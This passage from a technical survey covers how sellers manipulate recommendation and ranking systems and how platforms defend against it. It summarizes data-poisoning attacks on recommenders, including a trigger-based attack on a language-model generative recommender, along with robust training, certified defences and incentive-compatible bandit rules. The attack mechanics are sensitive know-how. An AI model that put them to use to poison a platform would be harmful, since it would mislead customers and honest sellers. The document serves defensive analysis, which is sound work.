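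M²UCB-V has a similar drawback. For an assumed budget of C, it first collects 10 × C observations of every item. If C is 1,000, each new product needs 10,000 views before the algorithm ranks it by its own feedback, and 100 new products need a million views in total. The published algorithms all assume a fixed set of products, so their bounds don't account for the effect of adding new ones.

Little evidence shows how these algorithms behave with real customers. Golrezaei and colleagues used simulated users, Ghaffari and colleagues simulated clicks from stored ratings, and neither group reports a trial on a live platform. A designer can reduce the risk of adopting a robust algorithm by introducing it first where an attack is most likely, such as in a new category, and keeping the existing algorithm for a random share of visitors there. Comparing real purchases in the two groups would show how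 much the robust algorithm reduces purchases when nobody is attacking.

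## Protecting recommenders trained on stored ratings and purchases

Robust ranking algorithms protect a platform that learns from each click as it arrives. A recommender trained on stored ratings and purchases needs other defences, because false records can affect even users who have never encountered the promoted product.

### How a few false accounts change a recommendation

Collaborative filtering, the usual method, predicts what a user will like from the choices of users with similar records. The platform stores a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Simple systems compare the columns, and if mostly the same people bought two items, they recommend one to people who have the other. Newer systems learn an embedding (a list of numbers) for every user and item, and recommend the items whose numbers best match the user's. The systems fit these numbers to the table, so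 items with the same buyers end up with similar numbers.

A few accounts can affect recommendations because the table of ratings and purchases is nearly empty. The Amazon book data that Mao and colleagues use has 172,066 records for 20,679 books, or about eight per book. Most pairs of books share few or no buyers, so a handful of extra joint purchases makes a large difference.

Suppose a camping shop measures the similarity of two products as

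buyers of both / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

Nine people have bought a tent, 16 have bought a lantern, and six have bought both. Only three people have bought a certain stove, and one of them has also bought the tent. Ana has bought only the tent. The stove's seller opens accounts that each buy the tent and the stove.

| False accounts | Tent and lantern | Tent and stove | Recommended to Ana |
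|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / √(9 × 16) = 0.50 | 1 / √(9 × 3) = 0.19 | Lantern |
| 2 | 6 / √(11 × 16) = 0.45 | 3 / √(11 × 5) = 0.40 | Lantern |
| 3 | 6 / √(12 × 16) = 0.43 | 4 / √(12 × 6) = 0.47 | Stove |

Three accounts are enough to change the recommendation for Ana and every other tent buyer in her position. If the tent had 900 buyers and the lantern 1,600, with 600 in common, the seller would need 226 accounts. A seller needs far fewer accounts to manipulate products with few records.

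### From hand-made profiles to optimized ones

Researchers first called this a shilling attack, and Mao and colleagues trace the work on it back to 2004. Early attackers created false profiles using simple rules, and *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes the two best known. In a random attack, each false account pairs the promoted item with items chosen at random. In a bandwagon attack, each account pairs it with very popular items, which gives the account something in common with many real users. Other early attacks targeted one group of customers or gave a rival's item the lowest rating. According to *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025), these methods lost much of their effect as recommenders became more robust.

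In 2016, Li and colleagues treated the choice of false records as an optimization problem, and most later attacks do the same. Let D be the real records, D′ the false ones and θ the numbers that the recommender learns. The attacker looks for the D′ that minimizes

A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(D + D′, θ)

L is the recommender's ordinary training error. A is the attacker's measure of failure, which falls as the promoted item rises in users' lists. The attacker rarely knows the real system, so it solves the problem on a substitute model and relies on the same false records also working on the platform's model.

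As a result, false profiles no longer follow a fixed rule that a filter can look for. A defence that alters the platform's training also only changes L, so an attacker who knows the defence can use the altered L in its calculation.

### What recent attacks achieve

Three attacks published since August 2025 are evaluated by their hit rate, the share of users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the promoted item.

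| Study | False records | Test data | Hit rate | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues (IndirectAD) | 0.1% of users | Books, craft supplies, games and films, with 6,040 to 31,971 users | Top 20, one standard model: books 0 to 1.14%, games 0 to 0.83%, films 5.36% to 6.51% | Detectors only |
| Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (RAGAN) | 3% of users | Musical instruments, car parts and Yelp, with 1,429 to 2,928 users | Top 10: 13% to 63% on models that use only ratings | No independent detector |
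| *AlignPoison* | 0.5% of histories | Industrial goods, office goods and short videos, with under 40,000 training interactions each | Top 10: up by 21.5 to 36.7 points, after one particular item | Detectors only |

IndirectAD promotes a product by linking it to a trigger, an item that the recommender will readily show to the intended customers. The attacker creates false accounts that contain both items, so the recommender treats them as related. In the tests, the attacker had data on only half the users, while the recommender trained on all of them. On the book data, five false accounts raised the hit rate in a group of similar users from zero to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%.

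These rates make the attack look more dangerous than it is. When the attackers targeted a random third of the users instead, they reached 0.40% of them. That third is about 7,300 of the 21,965 users in the book data, so the ten accounts reached at most 30 people. A seller who has to buy something with each account would not recover the cost from three viewers per account, especially as the trigger probably belongs to another seller and has to be bought at full price. The attack makes more sense on a platform that learns from clicks, where a false account costs very little.

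RAGAN adds written reviews to the false ratings. Yang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write a review for each rating, modelled on real reviews of similar products. This makes the accounts look more natural and also lets them influence recommenders that learn from review text. On the data for musical instruments, 43 false accounts among 1,429 users put the promoted product in the top ten for 56% of the users of DeepCoNN, one such recommender, which had shown it to nobody before. Seven accounts reached 33%. (Reviews written to sway a language model that ranks products directly are a separate problem.)

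*AlignPoison* deals with generative recommenders, in which a language model reads the codes of a user's past items and writes the code of the next one. The order of items matters greatly in these systems. When false histories made up 1% of the industrial data, histories of random items ending in the promoted product raised its hit rate by 0.1 points. Inserting a popular item, called the trigger, just before the product increased the gain to 43.3 points. The full attack, which also chooses the items before the trigger, increased it to 52.4 points.

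These increases apply only to users whose most recent item is the trigger. If 2% of users had just bought it, an increase of 36.7 points among them would be about 0.7 points across all users. But those may be the customers an accessory seller most wants to reach. The attacker plans the false histories by sending test queries to the recommender, and limiting these queries helps only a little. On the video data, the attack gained 18.4 points with a query limit of 20 and 23.2 points with no limit.

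Competitors can also manipulate platforms that leave the data on users' devices. In federated training, each device computes an update to a shared model and sends only the update, so the platform has no stored ratings to inspect. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) promoted items to a chosen group of users, with little effect on everyone else, when 0.1% of participants were malicious.

### Training that gives false records less influence

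*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* divides defences into those that filter out false records and those that make the model more robust. With robust training, the platform doesn't have to decide which accounts are false, so it cannot ban an honest user by mistake, though the model can still ignore that user's records.

The simplest method changes the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes. An ordinary squared-error loss gives the most weight to the records that fit worst, while a trimmed loss leaves them out, assuming that many are false. Suppose a product has 20 honest ratings that average three stars and five false ratings of five stars. The platform calculates the average, drops the five ratings furthest from it, recalculates, and repeats until the result stops changing.

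| Honest ratings | Plain average | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| Five 2s, ten 3s and five 4s | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| Four each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3.40 | 3.95 |

Trimming removes exactly the false ratings when honest users roughly agree, but when they disagree it removes the honest one-star ratings and makes the product look better than if the platform had done nothing. The same thing can happen in a full recommender, where users with unusual tastes fit the model badly and careful fakes, such as the profiles RAGAN builds from real ones, fit it well.

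Adversarial training takes a different approach. Before each update, the system works out which small change to the users' and items' embeddings would damage its recommendations most. It then adjusts the embeddings to perform well both with and without that change. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, write the training error as

L(θ) + λ × L(θ + Δ)

Δ is the most damaging change of size ε or less, and λ sets its weight. If that change can raise or lower any score by up to 0.1, the lantern is sure to stay ahead of the stove only if its score is more than 0.2 higher.

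The method requires no information about the attack, but its formula does not link ε to a number of fake accounts. A platform has to test how many fake accounts a given ε can withstand, and the number may be different for the next attack.

Choosing ε is also difficult because an attack usually affects only a minority of users, and an ε large enough to protect them makes recommendations worse for everyone else. To find a way to identify the users at risk, Zhang and colleagues ran random and bandwagon attacks on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, and checked ten times during training which users had a promoted item in their top 50. Most users never did, and almost none did at every check. The users most at risk were those whose records the model fitted best. A model that has learned the detailed connections between one person's record and other people's has also learned the false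 ones. This suggests that making a recommender more accurate can also make it easier to manipulate.

Vulnerability-aware adversarial training therefore uses a larger ε for users whom the model fits well and a smaller one for the rest. It reduced the average success of attacks by 21.53%, and recommendation quality was 12.36% higher than with the ordinary model, so the usual objection that adversarial training makes recommendations worse does not apply here. But the defense leaves most of an attack's effect in place. If the 21.53% is a relative reduction, an attack that would have reached 1,000 users still reaches about 785.

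Newer attacks have more than offset such gains. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) modifies existing attacks so that their false records work on a wider range of models, and tests them on MovieLens 1M against three defences. One removes suspected fakes, one adds its own fake users during training, and one, PamaCF, is a form of adversarial training that adapts to each user. PamaCF did best. On one model, it reduced an older attack's hit rate from 1.53% to 1.23% and the modified attack's from 3.62% to 2.34%. The modified attack therefore had a higher hit rate against PamaCF than the older attack had against no defence.

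### Guaranteeing that some recommendations survive

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that each new defence of this kind invites an attack that gets around it. It proposes a certified defence instead, which comes with a proof of robustness. A recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for a user if at least r of the N items it would recommend without an attack stay in the list when there are up to e fake users. The fake users may rate every item however they like, and the attacker may know all the data and the algorithm.

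PORE can turn any recommender into one with such a guarantee:

1. It draws a random sample of users and trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
2. That recommender votes for one item for each user in its sample.
3. PORE repeats this many times, 100,000 by default, and recommends to each user the N items with the most votes.

The guarantee works because a few fake users cannot get into every sample. MovieLens 100K, a small set of film ratings, has 943 users. If PORE draws samples of 200, a single fake user gets into about 21% of them. The other 79% produce the same votes as they would have without an attack. The attacker can therefore add at most about 27 false votes for every 100 clean ones.

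Suppose a platform recommends the three items with the most votes, and 100 clean votes are split between a lantern (45), boots (25), a map (12), a rope (8), a stove (6) and a cup (4). An attacker can push out the map by lifting the rope above it, which takes a handful of votes. Pushing out the boots as well means lifting both the rope and the stove to 25, which takes 17 + 19 = 36 votes. Pushing out all three means lifting the rope, the stove and the cup to 45, which takes 117. One fake user can add only 27 votes, so at least two of the three original items stay.

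| Fake users | False votes per 100 clean ones | Original items sure to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 61 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 103 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 158 | 0 of 3 |

The theorem in *PORE* uses the same comparison, but with cautious estimates of the vote shares, because nobody can train a model on every possible sample. With the default settings, the chance that the guarantee is wrong for even one user is at most 0.1%.

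In this example, the guarantee no longer holds once there are four fake users, or 0.4% of the total. Smaller samples would make it hold against more fake users. With samples of 50, four fake users could add only about 24 false votes per 100 clean ones. But each model would then learn from a quarter as much data, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that very small samples make the recommendations less accurate.

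With moderate samples, PORE lost little accuracy. Jia and colleagues compared it with ordinary training when nobody was attacking, and measured the share of each user's top ten recommendations that the user had rated in data held back from training. With a simple item-based recommender, that share went from 33.1% under ordinary training to 33.3% under PORE on MovieLens 100K, and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens 1M. With a stronger base model on MovieLens 1M, it rose from 32.4% to 36.3%, perhaps because voting evened out the errors of single models. This comparison used samples of 300 and 1,000 users, whereas most of the guarantees come from samples of 200 and 500. They report that accuracy without an attack was similar across sample sizes, so the mismatch may not matter much.

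Computing time is a bigger drawback, because a platform has to train up to 100,000 models instead of one. For MovieLens 10M, the researchers trained only 1,000 because each model took longer to train. Using fewer models widens the margins of error, which weakens the guarantees.

PORE has two other limits that matter more to a marketplace. Calculating its guarantee requires a clean set of ratings, which a platform under attack may not have. The guarantee also covers only attacks that make recommendations worse in general, not attacks that promote a particular product. Even if eight of the ten items in every user's list are guaranteed to stay, a promoted product can take one of the other two places. Jia and colleagues leave the problem of limiting how many users would see such a product to future work.

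The theorem is more useful against sabotage. It works for any set of items, so a platform can check whether a particular product is sure to stay in a user's list. In the example, the lantern drops out only if the boots, the map and the rope all overtake it, which takes 90 false votes. The lantern is therefore safe from two fake users but not from three.

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) obtains a guarantee of the same form by randomly deleting users and individual ratings before each training run. The guarantee is that a user's recommendations include at least a certain number of the items the user really likes. A promoted product can still take one of the other places, so this guarantee does not limit promotion either.

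### Why published results mislead

These studies can lead a platform to overestimate or underestimate its own risk, because their tests differ from real attacks in ways that exaggerate the strength of some attacks and the effectiveness of some defences.

Many attackers in these tests know more than a real attacker would. Yang and colleagues designed the RAGAN attack for attackers who have only part of the platform's data, but their main results come from attackers who have all of it. When they tested it with half the data, hit rates fell by 4% to 14%, for example from 63% to 58%. Assuming full data therefore exaggerated this attack's success only slightly, though a real seller may well have much less than half.

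The small size of the datasets distorts the results more. In the same study, the random attack, one of the oldest known, put its product in the top ten for 26% of users on the musical instruments data. The attack is crude, so the dataset is probably very easy to manipulate, which would also explain part of RAGAN's 63%. On a platform with a million users, RAGAN's 3% would mean 30,000 accounts instead of 43. Mao and colleagues warn that their results on public data are not direct evidence about large commercial platforms.

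An attack can look impressive because researchers compare it with a weak one. Mao and colleagues compare IndirectAD with one earlier attack, from 2020. On the book data, with a random third of users as targets and 0.1% false accounts, the older attack scores zero in their main comparison and IndirectAD scores 0.40%. In a later test with apparently the same settings, the older attack scores 0.31% and IndirectAD 0.74%. IndirectAD does better in both, but its score in the second is only a little over twice the older attack's.

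Tests of whether an attack can escape detection are often the weakest part of a study. Mao and colleagues and *AlignPoison* both use a detector from 2015. When set to flag 1% of honest users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake users in *AlignPoison*, which is hardly better than chance. On IndirectAD it scored no more than 0.22 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It therefore consistently rated fake users as less suspicious than real ones, and a defender could score at least 0.78 by reversing its ratings. For RAGAN, the researchers plotted real and fake profiles as represented by a detector they had trained the attack to fool, and the two overlapped. This shows that the training worked, but an independent detector might still tell the profiles apart.

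Researchers also test defences under easy conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that filters often depend on assumptions about how fake users behave, or on labelled examples of earlier attacks, and may fail when a real attack looks different. Platforms rarely have usable production data in which the fake users are known (*Towards Robust Recommendation*, 2024), so researchers test defences on fake users they invent.

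Without common standards, each research group also picks its own datasets, budgets and methods to compare against. *RecAD* (Wang, 2023) attributes unfair comparisons in the field to the lack of an accepted benchmark, and offers a shared library of attacks, defences and settings. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides another library for comparing attacks.

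Finally, a platform that monitors only the accuracy of its recommendations can miss an attack. *AlignPoison* left accuracy almost unchanged for users outside the trigger group. Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, added fake users who chose items at random, by popularity or from a single genre. The standard accuracy score stayed fairly stable, but a measure of how similar the recommended lists remained often fell almost to zero. Two models can predict the next purchase equally well and still recommend items from quite different sellers.

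### A test that a defence should pass

*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) sets three requirements for a defence against promotion. The defence should keep the promoted items as popular as they were before the attack, preserve the accuracy of recommendations, and add no more computing time than the platform can tolerate. The defender must do this without knowing which attack was used or which items were promoted.

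To check these requirements, a platform can start by training its recommender twice on the cleanest data it has, once with the defence and once without. Comparing the two shows how much the defence harms recommendations when nobody is attacking. The platform should make this comparison separately for new products, rarely bought products and users with unusual tastes, since the trimming example shows that a defence can suppress an honest minority's feedback while barely changing the overall average.

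The platform should then add as many false accounts as a seller could afford and train again. In the earlier promotion example, this was 47 false purchases on a site that accepts feedback only from buyers, and 266 false reviews on an open one. Testing the same counts on a small sample of the platform's data and on the full data would show whether the number of false accounts or their percentage of the total matters more. The platform should test random, optimized and triggered attacks, including some that sabotage a popular product. It should test each attack on many target products, because one lucky choice can dominate a result based on a few dozen users.

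The most important attacker to include is an adaptive one that knows the defence. This attacker replaces the ordinary training error L in its optimization problem with the training procedure that the platform will really use, then searches again for the best false records. Against a trimmed loss, it would choose records that fit well enough to avoid trimming. Against vulnerability-aware training, it might target users whom the model fits less well and the defence protects less. If the adaptive attack does much better than the others, the defence depended on the attacker not knowing about it. A certified defence doesn't need this test for what its proof covers, but PORE would still need it for promotion attacks.

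The amount of protection a platform needs depends on how much false feedback costs the attacker. Suppose an attack with 15 false purchases reaches 1,000 users, 2% of them buy, and the seller keeps $16 on each sale. The attack brings in $320. At $17 per false purchase, it costs $255, so the seller gains $65. If a defence as strong as vulnerability-aware training cuts the number of users reached to 785, the attack brings in about $251 and the seller loses $4. On a site where each false record costs $3, the same defence only reduces the gain from $275 to $206. Giving more weight to verified purchases than to clicks or open reviews makes each false record more expensive, so even a modest defence can deter sellers.

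## Setting rules under which sellers gain nothing by inflating their own results

The defences described so far limit the damage from manipulation. A platform can also influence how sellers behave, because they adapt to whatever rule decides their exposure. Economists call a rule incentive compatible if no participant gains by acting dishonestly. Such rules are well suited to deterring sellers from inflating their own results through misleading photographs, duplicate listings, false product descriptions or unreported sales.

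### When sellers can only inflate their own record

Ordinary UCB copes well when, as in the model of Feng and colleagues, each seller can alter only its own results, within a budget, because real users' clicks dilute the false ones. If the seller of a weaker product has bought x false clicks, UCB shows the product on average at most

max(3x / gap, 81σ² ln T / gap²) + 3

times. The gap is the difference between its true click rate and the best one, and σ² reflects how much single results vary (1/4 for clicks).

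If products A and B have click rates of 0.30 and 0.25 and there are a million visitors, the logarithmic term allows B about 112,000 views. The platform would lose 5,600 clicks from those views even if B's seller were honest. The other term exceeds the logarithmic one only after about 1,870 false clicks. Each false click after that can give B at most 60 more views and lose the platform at most three more clicks.

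In the earlier capture example, the same platform lost 50,000 clicks because of about 1,030 fake visits. The two results are consistent because those visitors also withheld clicks from A until UCB stopped showing it, which this model doesn't allow. Even visitors hired only to promote B break the guarantee, because they lower A's average when they leave A's page without clicking.

If sellers can alter only their own results, a platform may do better to keep UCB than to switch to a robust algorithm. Feng and colleagues note that their bound is smaller than that of Gupta and colleagues' BARBAR by a factor of K, the number of products. Feng and colleagues also simulated UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy with three sellers over 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling lost the least, and the losses of all three algorithms grew roughly in line with the total budget.

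UCB limits the platform's loss, but sellers still profit from inflating their results, so making inflation unprofitable takes a different kind of rule. Feng and colleagues prove that under UCB, a seller's best plan is to spend its whole budget as early as possible, whatever the other sellers do. If ratings have a maximum, this means raising each result to the maximum until the budget runs out.

### Listings that promise more than they deliver

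A seller can use a flattering photograph or an exaggerated title to raise its click rate without faking any clicks. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models this as a "strategic click-bandit". The platform announces its algorithm, and each seller then chooses a click rate s, between 0 and 1, by deciding how enticing to make its listing. Each seller wants as many clicks as possible. After each click, the platform also sees how much the visitor valued the item. The seller can't change the average of this value, μ.

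The platform likes clicks on good items but dislikes listings that mislead. One of the paper's examples gives a recommendation the value

u(s, μ) = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. The click rate that maximizes this value is

s* = (1 + 1/(2λ)) × μ

Suppose λ is 5 and two hosts, A and B, offer flats with post-click values of 0.6 and 0.5. The platform would like their click rates to be 0.66 and 0.55. Two obvious rules would lead A to exaggerate, even if the platform knew everything about both flats.

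| Platform's rule | Click rate A chooses | Value per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| A behaves as the platform would like | 0.66 | 0.378 |
| Always recommend the flat with the higher post-click value | 1.00 | −0.200 |
| Always recommend the listing with the higher u | 0.81 | 0.263 |

Under the rule based on post-click value, A wins whatever its listing looks like, so it makes the listing as enticing as it can. Under the rule based on u, A exaggerates until it is only just as good for the platform as B at its best, which turns all of A's advantage over B into extra clicks for A. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under both rules the platform's loss is proportional to the number of visitors.

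The paper's alternative is UCB-S (UCB with screening), which recommends the item with the highest plausible post-click value. It keeps confidence intervals for each item's click rate and post-click value, and permanently drops an item if no post-click value in the second interval would justify any click rate in the first. An honest seller's risk of being dropped is very small, at most about 1/T² by the paper's calculation. If UCB-S has dropped every item, it recommends items at random.

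With 100,000 visitors and averages equal to their true values, UCB-S drops A after about 4,900 views if A chooses a click rate of 0.81, and A gets about 4,000 clicks. If A chooses 0.66, UCB-S keeps it, and A gets about 97,000 views and 64,000 clicks.

A can still exaggerate a little, because the intervals never shrink to zero. It can go up to about 0.695 and gain about 3,400 clicks, while the platform loses about 600 units of value. B will get only a few thousand views, so its intervals stay wide and it could go as high as about 0.79. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. At any Nash equilibrium, the best sellers stay within about √(K log T / T) of the desired click rate, and weaker sellers deviate further the worse their items are.

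Over T visitors, that small margin adds up to a regret of order √(KT log T) at every equilibrium. They also prove that for any rule, there are cases in which the regret is at least of order √(KT) at every equilibrium. For two sellers and 100,000 visitors, these bounds are about 1,500 and 450, ignoring constants. In the worst case, therefore, no rule can improve on UCB-S by more than a factor of order √(log T).

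In the simulation, four sellers started with a click rate of 1 and adjusted it after each of 20 rounds of 50,000 visitors. All four stayed close to 1 under ordinary UCB, while the best seller settled near the desired rate under UCB-S. UCB-S lost more than UCB at first because it dropped the exaggerating sellers and then chose at random.

### Many copies of one item

UCB gives every new item a chance. A seller who lists the same item several times gets that chance several times over, as Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) show in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*. They prove that under a standard version of UCB, a seller always gains by adding more copies. With products A and B again at click rates of 0.30 and 0.25, a million visitors, and the confidence radius √(2 ln T / n), the effect is roughly this:

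| Copies of B | Views of B in total | Clicks the platform loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 450 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 753,000 | 37,600 |

Every copy's recorded clicks are real, so a filter for false clicks would find nothing. A platform could search for duplicates, but that takes a lot of resources and produces errors.

Giving every seller an equal share of the visitors would remove the incentive to list copies, but bad sellers would then get as much exposure as good ones. Hierarchical UCB avoids this by first using UCB to pick a seller, based on the combined record of all that seller's items, and then using UCB again to pick one of those items. A seller's hundred copies share the views that a single listing would have received. If the seller also has better items, the copies make those harder to find. The seller therefore gains nothing by copying, and even a tiny listing fee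 would turn it into a loss. When every seller lists only its best item, the regret bound for A and B is about 2,200 clicks.

Some sellers will copy their items anyway, out of habit or because they don't understand the rule. In one simulation, three weak sellers listed each of their items 1,000 times, while the two best sellers listed their good item 10 times and each of their two poor items 100 times. Hierarchical UCB lost clicks at an almost constant rate because it gave the best seller too few views to find the good item among the copies. A robust version considers only a limited random sample of each seller's listings and tests each seller for longer. It found the best item, but lost more clicks than Hierarchical UCB when the best seller didn't copy.

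A seller may not know which of its own items is best. A video maker with two unreleased videos might upload one of them twice. The platform then finds the better video sooner if that is the one copied, and later if it is not. *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi, 2023) proves that under UCB the expected gain can exceed the expected loss, so hierarchical UCB no longer prevents copying. The paper's remedy keeps the two steps but replaces UCB with explore-then-commit, which tests every option a fixed number of times and then stays with the winner. It also clears the records of a seller's items between the two steps. Its regret still grows more slowly than the number of visitors.

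### False product descriptions

Many platforms match products to users by features such as size, material or location, and rely on sellers to state them. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) checks each seller's claims against the experience of customers who bought similar products from other sellers. The method requires no payments or fines.

Suppose a seller describes its jackets as waterproof. The platform uses data on other sellers' waterproof jackets to estimate that such a jacket should satisfy between 57% and 63% of buyers. It estimates that this seller's jackets satisfy between 40% and 50%. The seller's whole range is below the expected range, so the platform drops the seller. The seller can't lower the standard it has to meet, because the platform doesn't use the seller's own data to set it.

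If everyone is honest, COBRA very probably never drops anyone, and its regret is of order d√T, where d is the number of features. If sellers exaggerate, the bound becomes

C × d√T + √(NT)

where N is the number of sellers and C, which is at least 1, measures how much less certain the platform would be without one seller's data. C is low when many sellers offer similar things. The bound also depends on a condition that exaggeration itself can break: the platform's optimistic estimate must not fall below the true value of the features a seller claims.

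Verma and colleagues give an example where both safeguards fail. One seller's product is worth 1/2 and another's is worth 1/4, but the worse seller claims features worth 1. The platform always picks the worse product and loses 1/4 on every visit. Because it never picks the better product, it gets no data on it and has nothing to compare the claim with.

A competitor can also use the test against an honest seller by understating its own product's features. The platform then expects too much of similar products, and the honest seller may fail to meet that expectation. Verma and colleagues exclude this case from their incentive guarantee and call it an open problem.

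In the main experiments, with five simulated sellers, one of whom exaggerated, COBRA lost less than two standard algorithms and an earlier method designed for misreported features.

### Hidden sales and quiet agreements

Sellers can also hold back value. A contractor can do the minimum, a shop can offer a smaller discount than it could afford, and an advertiser who pays the platform a share of each sale can underreport its sales. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models this by letting each seller decide how much of the value it produces to pass on.

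Suppose one seller produces 1 each time the platform picks it and another produces 0.8. If they compete, the stronger seller passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the platform, is picked almost every time and keeps about 0.2 per visit. If both pass on nothing, the platform gets nothing and picks them about equally often, so they keep an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per visit, which is more than either keeps by competing.

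The sellers don't have to talk to each other, as long as each can see whom the platform picks. The seller who has fallen behind offers a tiny amount and the one ahead offers nothing, so the algorithm moves back towards the one behind. If one gets too far ahead, the other starts offering everything it earns, which ends the arrangement. Braverman and colleagues prove that this can work against any algorithm that has low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. For more than two sellers, their proof requires the best two to be fairly close. An algorithm designed for the worst adversary can therefore do very badly against sellers who only want to make money. The proof shows only that such an arrangement can be stable, and other equilibria may be better for the platform.

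They propose a rule that resembles a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid:

1. The platform picks each seller once and asks how much it produces on average.
2. It tells the seller with the highest figure what the second-highest figure is, and picks that seller as long as it passes on that amount every time.
3. At the end, it gives the sellers some extra picks, calculated so that each does best by having stated its true average.

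In the example, the platform gets about 0.8 per visit. No rule can guarantee more than the second-best seller's average in the worst case, because the best seller only has to beat the second-best.

The rule does less well when sellers can't pass on more than they have just earned, as when an advertiser can hide a sale but not invent one. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the platform's loss can then reach the order of T^(2/3). Their own rule, which drops sellers as it learns, reduces the loss to √(KT log T). A seller that hides sales looks worse, so the platform drops it sooner. Dropped sellers receive a bonus at the end, which is larger the closer their reported average came to the best one. The best seller gets back the difference between its own average and the runner-up's.

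For example, suppose three sellers turn 30%, 25% and 15% of visits into sales, there are a million visits, and sellers owe the platform a $1 fee on each sale, which they could keep by not reporting the sale. By the paper's formulas, the platform would collect about $297,000 and pay $53,000 in bonuses, including $47,500 to the best seller. It would keep about $244,000, close to the $250,000 in fees that a million visits would produce at the second-best seller's 25% rate. The rule doesn't protect against fake orders, because it assumes that sellers can't report sales that never happened.

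Removing the incentive to lie often slows a platform's learning. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) quantifies this tradeoff for auctions in which suppliers bid to provide a service. The platform first collects data without regard to the bids, then fixes the payments. If it also stops learning whom to choose at that point, suppliers gain nothing by lying, but its regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). If it shortens the first phase and keeps learning, its regret drops to order √T, but the total error in incentives rises to order T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the first approach gives a regret of 10,000 and no incentive error, while the second gives a regret of 1,000 and an incentive error of about 31,600.

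The remedy for sellers who don't know their own items has the same structure. If the platform fixes the number of tests for each option in advance, sellers can't influence it, but the platform wastes views on clearly bad options.

### Where the assumptions break down

**A known horizon.** UCB-S uses the total number of visitors, T, in its confidence intervals. A wrong guess does little harm, because T enters only through its logarithm. If the platform in the clickbait example assumed ten million visitors instead of 100,000, it would need about 6,900 views instead of 4,900 to catch A.

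How long the seller plans to stay matters more. A host who plans to leave after 4,000 views has no reason to fear removal after 4,900, and neither does one who can return under a new name. Bonuses paid at the end raise a similar problem, because a marketplace has no last day. It could pay them every quarter, but the proofs treat the whole period as a single game.

COBRA assumes that sellers don't collude, since colluding sellers could all exaggerate the same feature and confirm each other's claims. Hierarchical UCB assumes that each account belongs to a different seller. A seller who opens ten accounts gets ten chances, just as a seller who lists ten copies does under ordinary UCB. The 2021 replication paper argues that accounts are much harder to copy than listings because registration requires something like a bank account. The protection Hierarchical UCB offers therefore depends on how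 well the platform checks identities.

These rules assume that sellers work out their best response, but real sellers may not. Under UCB, a seller should spend its manipulation budget as soon as its product appears. In the study of fake reviews on Amazon, however, few of the products were less than a month old when their sellers first sought fake reviews. This is only weak evidence, because Amazon's ranking isn't plain UCB.

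The clickbait simulation is more encouraging, because its sellers adjusted by trial and error instead of calculating an equilibrium. But every seller returned to the platform at the start of each round, whereas in practice a seller dropped by UCB-S would never get a second try. Verma and colleagues suggest removing sellers only temporarily so that they can learn, but the paper has no guarantee for that version.

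The threat of removal works only if sellers believe the platform will apply the rule even when that hurts the platform, for instance because the rule is public and automatic. Suppose host A sets its click rate at 0.75. The platform still gets 0.338 per visitor from A and could get at most 0.263 from B. It would lose more than a fifth of its value by removing A, and A knows this. If the platform makes exceptions for its largest sellers, it loses the guarantee for the sellers who matter most.

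### When to use incentives and when to tolerate corruption

Algorithms that tolerate false clicks need a limit on how many there are, and clickbait has no such limit. By raising its click rate from 0.66 to 0.81, host A changes what about 15,000 of 100,000 visitors do, for the price of one photograph. A corruption budget that large would make most of the algorithms' guarantees useless. Copied listings and false descriptions also cost little and affect every visitor. An incentive rule is the better choice for all three, since the platform knows which seller is responsible.

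Threatening to remove sellers doesn't deter them from sending fake visitors to a rival, however, because the platform doesn't know who sent the visitors. A removal rule also lets a saboteur get an honest rival removed. Suppose host A is honest and has had 2,500 real views. A rival then sends the 500-visit click farm from the threat model. Each worker clicks on A's listing and leaves at once, which the platform records as a post-click value of zero. A's click rate rises to 0.72 and its average post-click value falls to 0.46. Under the screening formula, UCB-S would then permanently drop A for clickbait, even though A never used any.

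A platform that faces both problems could widen each of UCB-S's intervals to allow for F fake users, as FAR does. With F at 500, A would survive this attack, but a host who really exaggerated to 0.81 would last about 16,800 views instead of 4,900. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs don't cover this combination, so a platform would have to simulate it before using it.

An easier step is to count only the experience of people who have paid. If the platform calculated the post-click value from completed stays, the rival would have to pay for a night in A's flat to make each false report. The platform would also have to calculate the click rate only from accounts that have booked before, because a click farm could otherwise still inflate it.

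## Protecting platforms that match two sides

The rules for sellers work because the platform alone decides which sellers it shows. On platforms for jobs, lodging or school places, both sides choose, and each place can go to only one person. Participants can lie about whom they prefer, or deliberately discourage someone they don't want.

### Deferred acceptance and who gains by lying

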